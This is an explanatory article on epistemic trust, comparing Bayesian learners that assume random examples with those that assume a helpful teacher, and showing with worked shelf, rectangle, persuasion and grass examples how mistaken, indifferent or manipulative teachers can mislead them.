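# Epistemic trust: how learners that assume a helpful teacher can be misled

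## What a learner assumes about its teacher

Epistemic trust is a learner's readiness to believe an informant, based on its estimate of how much the informant knows and whether the informant means to help. Psychologists and philosophers study it in people, who rely on one another for much of what they know. Engineers encounter it when they build machines that learn from people's examples, demonstrations or judgements. A learner that assumes its informant is knowledgeable and helpful can learn a lot from very little evidence. But it can be misled if the informant is mistaken, does not care, or wants it to believe something false, because it will draw equally strong conclusions from bad examples and good ones.

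A teacher might want to convey the concept "even numbers" with three examples. Both {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} qualify, and someone drawing at random from a fixed set of even numbers, replacing each after drawing it, would be equally likely to produce either. But *Showing versus Doing* (2016), a paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues on teaching by demonstration, points out that a naive learner who saw three 2s would probably think the concept was "the number 2". A sensible teacher would therefore choose the more varied set. A learner who knows that a sensible teacher chose the examples can infer from three 2s that the concept is narrower than "even numbers", because such a teacher would have used varied examples to convey the broader concept.

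### Bayes' rule and the literal learner

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this kind of reasoning exact. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When some data arrive, it multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that those data would have turned up if the hypothesis were true. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $h$ for a hypothesis and $d$ for the data,

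$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The likelihood, $P(d\mid h)$, represents the learner's beliefs about how its teacher chooses examples. Two learners with the same priors can see the same example and still reach different conclusions if they disagree about how the teacher chose it.

Suppose a robot has to learn the heaviest load $m$ that a shelf can bear. It initially assigns a probability of 1/8 to each whole number from 3 to 10. A teacher who knows $m$ shows the robot one load that the shelf can safely hold, 6.

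A literal learner treats examples as produced without regard to what it will infer from them. Here it supposes that the teacher picked a safe load at random from 1 to $m$, which gives every safe load a probability of $1/m$. Limits of 3, 4 and 5 are now out of the question. The equal priors cancel, and what remains is

$$P(m=6\mid 6)=\frac{1/6}{1/6+1/7+1/8+1/9+1/10}=\frac{0.167}{0.646}\approx 0.26.$$

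The literal learner's best single guess is 6, but it still thinks there is a 74% chance that the shelf can bear more.

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes two ways of choosing examples at random. In strong sampling, examples are drawn from the true instances of the concept, as in the shelf example above. In weak sampling, someone picks any object and then labels it correctly. For the shelf, this would mean picking a load from 1 to 10 and reporting "safe" or "unsafe". The likelihood of "6, safe" is then 1/10 for every limit from 6 upwards, and the robot gives each of the five remaining limits a probability of 0.20. A learner that assumes strong sampling favours small concepts, because each instance of a small concept is more likely to be picked. In both cases the learner is literal, meaning that it does not assume anyone was trying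 to tell it something.

### The pedagogical learner

A pedagogical learner assumes that a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples to help it reach the right conclusion. Shafto and colleagues write this as a pair of equations, one for each party:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

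In the first equation, the teacher knows the true $h$ and chooses data with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in $h$, raised to the power $\alpha$. The second equation applies Bayes' rule again, with the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood, so the learner infers $h$ from the teacher's choice. $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher favours the best example. At $\alpha=0$, the teacher shows any true example at random, and the pedagogical learner becomes a literal one. At $\alpha=1$, the teacher shows each example with probability proportional to the belief in $h$ it would produce. In the limit of infinite $\alpha$, the teacher always shows the best example.

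Go back to the shelf, with a true limit of 6 and a teacher who expects a literal learner. Showing a load of 1, 2 or 3 would leave that learner with a belief of 0.12 in the truth; a load of 4 would give 0.15, a load of 5 would give 0.20, and a load of 6 the 0.26 worked out above. With $\alpha=1$ the teacher divides each figure by the total over all six loads, 0.96, and so shows 6 with probability 0.27. That beats the 0.17 of a random choice, though not by much. With a very large $\alpha$ the probability goes to 1. The same holds for the other limits: the best load to show is the limit itself. (A limit of 3 is a slight exception. There 1, 2 and 3 serve equally well, because the robot knew from the start that the shelf could bear 3.)

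Now let the learner credit its teacher with always choosing the best example. Had the limit been 7, the teacher would have shown 7; had it been 8, the teacher would have shown 8. The likelihood of seeing 6 is therefore 1 if $m=6$ and 0 otherwise, and

$$P(m=6\mid 6)=\frac{1\times 1/8}{1\times 1/8+0}=1.$$

The robot concluded from one example that 7 was too heavy, though nobody had told it so. It assumed that the teacher would have shown 7 if 7 were light enough, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

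The learner's certainty also depends on its assumption that the teacher chooses perfectly. If it instead assumes a teacher with $\alpha=1$ who is addressing a literal learner, its probability for $m=6$ is only 0.35. This probability rises to 0.48 for $\alpha=2$, 0.70 for $\alpha=4$ and 0.95 for $\alpha=10$.

Those figures come from one round of reasoning, but the two equations refer to each other, so the reasoning can continue. A teacher who knows that the learner reads examples pedagogically will choose examples with that in mind, the learner can allow for it, and so on. Shafto and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at 1 and repeat the two steps until the numbers settle. They start from random sampling, and they have to specify a starting point because the equations generally have several solutions. They stress that the model describes the result of the reasoning, which a person might reach without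 working through the regress. In the shelf example, the procedure ends at 0.56. It would instead end at certainty if the teacher could show only loads from 3 to 10, because there would then be one load for each possible limit and the repeated adjustment would match each load to a limit.

| What the learner assumes on seeing "6" | m = 6 | m = 7 | m = 8 | m = 9 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any load from 1 to 10 at random, correctly labelled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
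| A safe load at random | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| A helpful teacher with α = 1, repeated until stable | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A teacher who always shows the best load | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations on 73 undergraduates using a task called the rectangle game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and clicks on points, which the computer marks as inside or outside. A learner sees only the marked points and has to draw the rectangle. The model predicts that a teacher showing two inside points will choose opposite corners, because a learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the two points. It also predicts that outside points will fall just beyond the edge.

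The 18 students who taught did almost exactly this. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners of the rectangle and 97% of their outside points fell in the band closest to it. In the learning task, the experimenters told 44 students (those 18 and 26 others) that a teacher had picked the points. These students tended to draw rectangles with the two inside points in the corners. The remaining 29 students chose two points themselves and asked whether they lay inside, and their rectangles showed no such pattern. The results were less clear with one point inside and one outside, where only the students who had taught first put the inside point towards a corner.

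A program, not a teacher, generated the 44 participants' points. Their rectangles were tight because of what the experimenters had told them about where the points came from.

The two groups of learners in the rectangle game also saw different points, so the game cannot show that the story alone makes the difference. A second experiment in the same paper varied the story and the examples separately. Eighty-four people each looked at three "widgets", which were lines of various lengths, and then rated how likely nine other lines were to be widgets too. Some saw lines that earlier participants had selected for teaching, and others saw lines drawn at random. Within each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the choice was random. The experiment measured how broadly people generalised, not how often they were right. People who believed the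 choice was random accepted a wider range of new lines, even when the lines they saw had been selected for teaching, so they got less out of the same examples. People who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them generalised most narrowly.

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes the comparison in which participants were told the examples were random as part of the rectangle game, but in the original paper it was part of the task with lines.

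### Machines with teachers

Most machine-learning methods treat training data as independent random draws from some source, which makes them literal learners. Ouyang and Frank studied what such a learner misses when the data come from people who are trying to help. They asked 40 online workers (and kept the data of 39) to teach text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings that fit the pattern and strings that do not. The workers often wrote pairs that differ by only a character or two, such as 12345, which fits, and 1234, which does not. Two Bayesian learners, a literal one and a pedagogical one that assumes the examples were chosen to help, then had to pick the right pattern from three candidates. At some settings the pedagogical learner gave the right answer a probability of about 0.8, where the literal one gave it 0.25. At worst it did no better than the literal one,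 and this happened at every setting with $\alpha=1$, where $\alpha$ is how sharply the learner assumes the teacher chooses examples. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may choose more sharply than that. With only three candidates per pattern, the study is little more than a proof of concept. The workers also mislabelled 6.6% of their strings, and Ouyang and Frank conjecture that such mistakes could be particularly harmful to a learner that expects help.

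A learner with continuous parameters, such as a neural network, cannot list its hypotheses and weigh each one. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to learners that improve by making small, repeated corrections to their parameters. The teacher sees a batch of examples and gives the learner the one that should move it furthest towards the truth. An ordinary learner just fits that example. The teacher-aware learner also adjusts its parameters to make it likely that a helpful teacher would have chosen that example over the others in the batch. Under mild assumptions, this extra inference provably helps, even though the teacher still believes that the learner is naive.

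A reward learner is a system that infers what people want from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback, and then acts on the inferred reward. The person who supplies this feedback is its teacher, and what it concludes depends on why it assumes that person acted as they did. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method of this kind, infers the objective that would make the observed behaviour sensible. *Showing versus Doing* notes that the method typically assumes the demonstrator is pursuing the objective, with some random error, rather than teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) calls a person who simply pursues the objective a literal human, as drivers are when an autonomous car learns from watching them. A pedagogic human instead acts to teach the objective to a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal. A robot can also assume that the human is pedagogic,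 and this matters in a block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where two equally good moves can differ in how well they signal the intended structure. A robot that ignores the signalling is limited in what it can learn from a move. A robot that expects the person to anticipate its response can complete the intended structure after one move, even if it initially gave that structure less than a one-in-three chance, provided the person chooses moves with near-perfect precision.

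### Trust and vigilance

The pedagogical equations assume that the teacher knows the truth and wants the learner to believe it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) say in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must likewise be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Both can vary with the situation. In their example, Joan may be a good authority on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They think benevolence is the main problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, so relying on their competence is usually reasonable. But a listener wants true information, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better.

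Epistemic vigilance is their term for the checks a listener makes on a message's source and content to guard against misinformation. They contrast it with blind trust, not with trust as such. They compare it to a crowded street, where people can walk close to strangers without worry because everybody pays some attention to everybody else. The pedagogical learner in the equations makes no such checks, though Shafto and colleagues mention that a learner could treat $\alpha$ as unknown and estimate it from the examples.

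The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people first accept what they hear and examine it only afterwards, if at all. Their participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite later work by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which people did not automatically accept statements such as "Patrick is a good father", which would be informative if false. They also ask how a listener who trusts by default could recognise when to doubt without already being somewhat vigilant, which seems a fair question to ask a machine's designer too.

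Kourken Michaelian has challenged the claim that vigilance keeps human communication honest. Sperber (2013) defends it in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, arguing that speakers are honest largely because their hearers are on guard. If Sperber is right, people's honesty toward watchful listeners is a poor guide to how they would treat a learner that checks nothing.

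## How a teacher can mislead

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant is both competent and benevolent, and a teacher can lack either quality. A mistaken teacher means to help but holds a false belief. An indifferent teacher isn't trying to teach, but the learner mistakes their behaviour for teaching. A manipulative teacher chooses lessons to give the learner a belief that serves the teacher and not the learner, and may first teach honestly for a while to earn trust. All three count as misleading teachers, whether or not they intend to mislead.

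Any of these people can mislead with a false example or a true one. The table shows how this might happen to the robot learning how much weight a shelf can hold.

| Teacher | False example | True example that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Believes that a shelf with a limit of 6 can bear 10, and says that 10 is safe | Believes that a shelf with a limit of 10 can bear only 3, and shows 3 |
| Indifferent | Says that 10 is safe without having checked | Puts a load of 3 on a strong shelf because that is what needs storing |
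| Manipulative | Wants to sell a weak shelf, and says that 10 is safe | Wants to sell a second shelf, and shows only 3 on a strong one |

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make a similar distinction for machine teaching, which means choosing training data that will lead a known learning algorithm to a chosen result. They call a teacher "honest" if it must label every example correctly, and "lying" if it may use any label. In some of their cases, the teacher is an attacker. For instance, an attacker who knows how a spam filter adjusts its threshold can send it specially designed emails until certain spam gets through.

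But a teacher who "lies" in this sense can still be helpful. Suppose the truth is $y=2x$ and the learner uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimate of the slope towards zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the correct example $x=1$, $y=2$ gives the learner a slope of 1, while the false example $x=1$, $y=4$ gives it the right slope, 2. A designer who checked only for wrong labels would reject this teacher and accept the one who shows 3 on a strong shelf.

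### Showing 3 when the limit is 10

The true limit is 10, and the teacher shows the robot a load of 3 and nothing else. A literal learner that takes this for a random safe load gets

$$P(m=3\mid 3)=\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+\dots+1/10}=\frac{0.333}{1.429}\approx 0.23,\qquad P(m=10\mid 3)=\frac{0.1}{1.429}\approx 0.07.$$

It leans the wrong way, but it would recover if it later saw the shelf hold 10.

A pedagogical learner that assumes its teacher always chooses the best load expects to be shown the limit itself. When it sees a 3, it therefore gives $m=3$ a probability of 1 and the true limit, $m=10$, a probability of 0, even though nobody told it anything false. Later evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is zero. A learner that assumes a less exact teacher still gives $m=10$ a positive probability, which is 0.025 at $\alpha=1$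 and about 0.00004 at $\alpha=4$.

The teacher's reason for showing 3 doesn't change that calculation, but it affects which assumption failed. If the teacher believes that the limit is 3, the pedagogical learner has correctly inferred the teacher's belief and copied the mistake. If the person was just storing things, the literal learner had the right model. Someone who puts random safe loads on a shelf with a limit of 10 will lead the pedagogical learner to the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Psychologists have tested whether people notice when a teacher leaves things out, but this learner can't, because it never considers the possibility.

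Literal learners can also be misled by selected truths. If the teacher shows 3 ten times, the learner that assumes random safe loads treats this as ten independent draws and becomes 94% sure that the limit is 3. A learner that assumes weak sampling (any load, correctly labelled) is safest here. "3 is safe" is equally likely under all eight limits, so this learner's beliefs don't change however many 3s it sees. No selection of true examples can lower its belief in the true limit. However, it learns less from a good teacher, and it is protected only if a load gives the same result every time. Where results vary by chance, as in drug trials, someone who shows only the favourable ones can mislead a learner that takes them for a fair sample.

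If the limit is 6 and the teacher falsely says that 10 is safe, only $m=10$ fits, so all these learners become certain of it and the robot overloads the shelf. False examples are therefore a danger to any learner that assumes labels are correct, while true examples chosen to mislead are mainly a danger to the pedagogical learner. A learner can allow for some wrong labels, as Ouyang and Frank's learners did. But when they were set to allow for the most wrong labels, the literal learner hardly changed its beliefs, and the pedagogical learner lost its advantage over the literal one.

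### When talk is cheap

A wary learner might know that its teacher has other interests and allow for them. Economists have studied how far a self-interested speaker can steer such a listener. Their best-known starting point is cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the better-informed party in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Their proof contained incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021) confirmed the result and supplied a correct proof in their *Corrigendum*.

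Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes, works through a version that fits the shelf. Let the limit be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The robot wants to guess it exactly, and the seller wants the guess to be 1 too high. If the robot believed exact figures, the seller would add 1 to each. If the robot then subtracted 1, the seller would add 2. Exact figures break down, but two vague words can survive:

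- The seller says "weak" for limits below 3 and "strong" for limits above 3.
- The robot guesses the middle of the range, which is 1.5 or 6.5.

A seller whose shelf can hold 2 wants the buyer to guess 3. The buyer will guess 1.5 if he says "weak" and 6.5 if he says "strong". Since 1.5 is closer to 3, he truthfully says "weak". The cutoff between the two words is 3 because a seller whose shelf can hold 3 wants a guess of 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so either word suits him equally well.

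A more biased seller can convey less. On a scale from 0 to 1 with bias $b$, the changeover falls at $1/2-2b$, and once $b$ reaches 1/4 the seller can convey nothing. A seller who wants a yes regardless of the facts can also convey nothing if the buyer's only decision is yes or no. But he can still be informative about something he has no stake in. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods truthfully says which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

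All of this assumes that the learner knows the teacher's motives. A credulous robot would believe the seller's inflated figure and guess 1 too high, or slightly less near the top of the scale. Surprisingly, it would do better than the wary robot, which has only "weak" and "strong" to go on. The credulous robot's average squared error is just under 1, compared with 3.1 for the wary one. Believing the seller is worse than ignoring the seller only when the bias exceeds about 3.3. But squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and overestimating a shelf's strength is worse because the shelf might collapse. The credulous robot also has no protection if the bias is larger than anyone thought.

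An audience may also be only partly naive. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) studied how the outcome depends on the proportion of naive listeners and the size of the speaker's bias. They found that as the range of possible truths grows without limit, the speaker's messages come to reveal everything. The speaker can still exaggerate. Listeners who know this can correct for it, but naive listeners end up with a false belief.

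### When the learner can check the facts

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Suppose every shelf seller has a test certificate giving a limit from 3 to 10 and wants the robot to guess as high as possible. If the robot took silence to mean an average shelf, 6.5, every seller with a 7 or better would show the certificate. Silence would then mean 3 to 6, with an average of 4.5, so sellers with a 5 or 6 would show theirs. After another round, only the seller with a 3 would gain nothing by showing it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer likewise treats silence as the worst possible news, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

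The buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something. If half the sellers have no certificate, silence is much weaker evidence of a low limit. The robot should then guess about 5.8, and sellers with limits of 3, 4 or 5 can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without a certificate. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one shown. A credulous buyer who inferred nothing from silence would keep guessing 6.5 however bad the hidden certificate was.

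Milgrom's buyer and the pedagogical learner both draw conclusions from what they were not shown. They agree if the teacher wants the shelf to look strong, since a load of 3 is then the most the teacher could show and the limit is probably 3. But someone trying to sell a second shelf wants this one to look weak, and would have demonstrated that it could not hold 4 if that were true. A suspicious robot that knew the motive, and knew that the teacher could have run that test, would conclude from the same demonstration that the limit was 10.

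### Steering with honest evidence

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the teacher a different power, which is to choose what to investigate. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5, and they assume she also convicts at exactly 0.5. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

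The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

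This works because she convicts only when her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. The prosecutor loses nothing by making her surer that some defendants are innocent, because she was going to acquit them anyway. He gains by raising her belief in the others' guilt just enough for her to convict. If she instead set sentences in proportion to her belief in guilt, no honest investigation could raise the average sentence, because her beliefs must average the 0.3 she started with. The same constraint means that if she raises the threshold to 0.9, he can obtain convictions in at most a third of cases, since $0.3/0.9=0.33$.

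Under the investigation the prosecutor prefers, the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if she ignored him and acquitted everybody. A credulous judge who took any incriminating result as proof would be right only 30% of the time, because the prosecutor could choose a test that incriminates everyone.

The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation in advance and being unable to distort or hide what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is often realistic. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a speaker who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same listener, so 60% is the most any prosecutor could get from this judge.

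The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior probability of guilt, though the judge does. If the prior were really 0.2, an investigation designed for a prior of 0.3 would raise the probability of guilt to only 37%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

The same prosecutor does very differently under the three sets of rules. The credulous judge in this table believes whatever the prosecutor says, infers nothing from silence, and treats any incriminating result as proof.

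| What the prosecutor can do | What the result assumes | Wary judge convicts | Credulous judge convicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say anything | The judge knows his motives | 0% | 100% |
| Show or withhold proof of guilt or innocence | The judge can check the proof and knows that he has it | 30% | 30% |
| Choose the investigation and report its outcome | He commits himself in advance | 60% | 100% |

The judge's credulity does no harm in the middle row only because she acquits by default. If her prior probability of guilt had been 0.6, silence would have left her ready to convict, and she would have convicted everybody.

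*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes withholding without lying and lying freely as two ends of a continuum. Many real teachers fall between the two. A teacher may be able to lie but have some reason to avoid it.

### When the learner does not know the motives

A learner is unlikely to know an unvetted teacher's motives, though sometimes this does no harm. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model the bullshitter, who neither knows nor cares about the truth, as a speaker with no information. They show that listeners can be better off when they are unsure whether the speaker knows anything.

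In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) reach a gloomier result for listeners who are unsure whether the speaker is good or bad. The bad speaker sends the messages that a good one would send if the truth were different, and listeners may still disagree about the truth after infinitely many messages. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its teacher is good and always shows the limit itself, and a 10% chance that its teacher is bad and shows 3 whatever the limit is. On seeing a 3, it gives $m=3$ a probability of 0.59 and each of the other seven limits 0.06. Either teacher would then keep showing 3, so seeing more 3s doesn't change these probabilities. The robot needs evidence from elsewhere, which it could get by carefully loading the shelf itself.

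## Deciding how much helpfulness to assume

People who build a learner often cannot choose its teachers, so they have to decide how much helpfulness it should assume. A learner that assumes more learns faster. Suppose the shelf's limit is 6 and a helpful teacher shows a load of 6. A pedagogical learner that expects to see the best load is certain of the limit after that one example. A literal learner that expects random safe loads needs 20 examples, the heaviest of them 6, before it is 95% sure, because even if the limit were 7, six out of seven random safe loads would be 6 or less.

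A designer can choose an intermediate level of assumed helpfulness by changing $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the learner expects its teacher to favor helpful examples. In this table, the learner assumes that its teacher is addressing a literal learner and picks each example independently.

| What the learner assumes | Belief in 6 after one 6 | Examples needed for 95% | Belief in the true limit of 10 after one 3 |
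|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe loads (α = 0) | 0.26 | 20 | 0.07 |
| α = 1 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.025 |
| α = 2 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.004 |
| α = 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.00004 |
| Always the best load | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the price of the speed.

### Grass and pavement

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask whether it is worse to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or teaching for ordinary behaviour. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination. It knows that the pavement is fine to walk on and has to infer whether the grass is too. If the grass is off limits, everyone keeps to the pavement. If the grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

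Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot concludes

$$P(\text{off limits}\mid\text{pavement})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac23.$$

A pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic too and would have crossed the grass if it were fine. When the human avoids the grass, the robot therefore gives "off limits" a probability of 1, which is too strong a conclusion if the human is literal. A literal robot watching a pedagogic human concludes too little.

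Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these pairings. They treat learning as a game in which the human and the robot share a payoff $U$, such as the accuracy of the robot's final guess. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pedagogic robot. Every such game satisfies three inequalities, each with a one-line proof:

- $U(H_1,R_1)\ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because the pedagogic robot is the best possible response to a pedagogic human.
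- $U(H_1,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because they define a pedagogic human as one who does at least as well as the literal human when the robot is literal.
- $U(H_0,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because the literal robot is the best possible response to a literal human.

Together, these rank the four pairings from best to worst, though adjacent pairings may tie: a pedagogic robot with a pedagogic human, a literal robot with a pedagogic human, a literal robot with a literal human, and a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

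The proof requires only that a pedagogic human do at least as well as a literal one when the robot is literal, so the human doesn't have to teach perfectly.

Suppose the robot's penalty in the grass example is the squared gap between its belief and the truth. When paired with a literal human, the literal robot is off by 1/3 in the half of cases where the grass is off limits, and by 2/3 in the quarter where the grass is fine but the person takes the pavement anyway. Its average penalty is 0.17.

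| Average penalty | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal robot | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The theorem guarantees that a literal robot with a pedagogic human (0.06) does no worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human (0.25). Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to think the literal robot is safer. But a designer chooses the robot, not the people it will meet, and so has to compare the numbers within each column. The pedagogic robot does 0.06 better with pedagogic people and 0.08 worse with literal ones, so in this game it is the better choice if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. The theorem doesn't determine this break-even share, which could be higher or lower in another game.

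The theorem also assumes that the teacher and the robot share a payoff. It therefore covers an indifferent teacher, who isn't trying to teach but gains as much as the robot does when the robot gets the right answer. A manipulative teacher falls outside the theorem because they gain when the robot is wrong and will look for behaviour that makes the literal robot do worse, which breaks the second inequality. A mistaken teacher can also break it by conscientiously teaching something false.

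### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on human data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty online participants moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points, and each point earned them two cents. The other squares came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost participants 2 points a step, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group scored only for their own route. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their route and then play a different grid, and that the learner's points would also count towards their bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe squares.

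Each robot had to guess the reward function from the routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the literal robot is better with teachers, but the pedagogic robot got no benefit from its assumption even in the situation it was built for.

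When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. So the problem was that real teachers didn't behave like the model, even with the settings that best matched the demonstrations. Only 70.0% of the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, while 89.7% of the other group fitted the literal model better. When 70% of the simulated humans followed the pedagogic model and 30% followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

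That explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. Milli and Dragan think these unknown departures are the more compelling reason to choose the literal robot. They also suggest building robots that people find easier to teach.

An obvious fix is to give the robot a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried a blend in which each step of a route has some chance of following the pedagogic model and otherwise follows the literal one. An even blend predicted the teaching group's routes far better than either model alone, and so did blends with only 1% of one model. But a robot that used the blend guessed the reward function no more accurately.

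They give a small example of how this can happen. People pursue goal A or goal B by making one of three moves. In the data, people with goal A made move 1 twice and move 2 once, and people with goal B made move 2 twice and move 3 four times. The robot starts by treating the two goals as equally likely.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moves 1, 2 and 3 under goal A | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
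| Chance of moves 1, 2 and 3 under goal B | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Probability of all the moves, given the goals | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of all the goals, given the moves | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 predicts the moves four times as well but is worse for inferring the goals. Moves 1 and 3 give the goal away under either model, so only move 2 matters. Model 1 treats move 2 as a coin toss, while Model 2 favours B, which was behind two of the three. (The paper prints the 0.148 as $(1/3)(2/3)^3$, which is a slip for $(1/3)(2/3)^2$.)

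The example also depends on a second error: the robot starts with even odds, although goal B was twice as common as goal A in the data. Model 2's mistake happens to offset this error. With the right starting odds, Model 1 would do better on both measures, scoring 0.148 to Model 2's 0.128 on the goals. No model can do better on average than a perfect model of people with correct starting odds, but nobody has one, and improving one part of an imperfect model can make its conclusions worse.

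### Teacher-aware algorithms

Yuan and colleagues had more luck with human teachers. Their learner adjusts its parameters $w$ by small steps of size $\eta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of its error on the example that the teacher chose, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over the whole batch, giving more weight to the examples that it thinks a helpful teacher would choose. The update is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta g-2\beta\eta^2(g-\bar g).$$

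An ordinary learner uses only the first two terms. The third term moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the ones the teacher passed over. $\beta$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in the shelf example, and setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary learner. In experiments with a program as the teacher and batches of 20, a learner that compared the chosen example with only one random reject still outperformed the ordinary learner.

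In the test with people, the learner had to work out which squares of a 5×5 map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, the participant saw ten random squares, each with an arrow showing which way to move from it, and picked the arrow that would help the learner most. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the ordinary one on every map, although it learned less from people than from the program. The extra term did not help when a teacher picked arrows at random, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the learner over-interpreting the examples.

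Differences between the tasks probably help explain why this result seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's. Yuan and colleagues' participants only had to pick the most helpful of ten arrows, and the learner knew all ten. In the coloured grids, people in the teaching group also earned points for their own routes and had far more routes to choose from. A learner can reason more safely about what its teacher passed over when it knows what the options were and the teacher's only goal is to teach.

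Yuan and colleagues also tried a teacher who always picked the least helpful true example. A learner with a negative $\beta$, which made it expect unhelpful choices, learned well, while the ordinary learner barely improved. But this required knowing in advance that the teacher was hostile. A designer who hasn't vetted the teacher doesn't know which sign to give $\beta$.

### What a literal robot misses

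The main argument against literal robots is that they respond less to what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jaime Fisac and their colleagues developed the view that people who know a robot is learning will act informatively, and that the robot should interpret their actions accordingly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Fisac and Elle Lazarski answer the objection that this makes robots too sensitive to whether people really are teaching. They say that a pedagogic robot responds more to people's actions than a literal one does, however accurate its model of them, and that this gives people more control.

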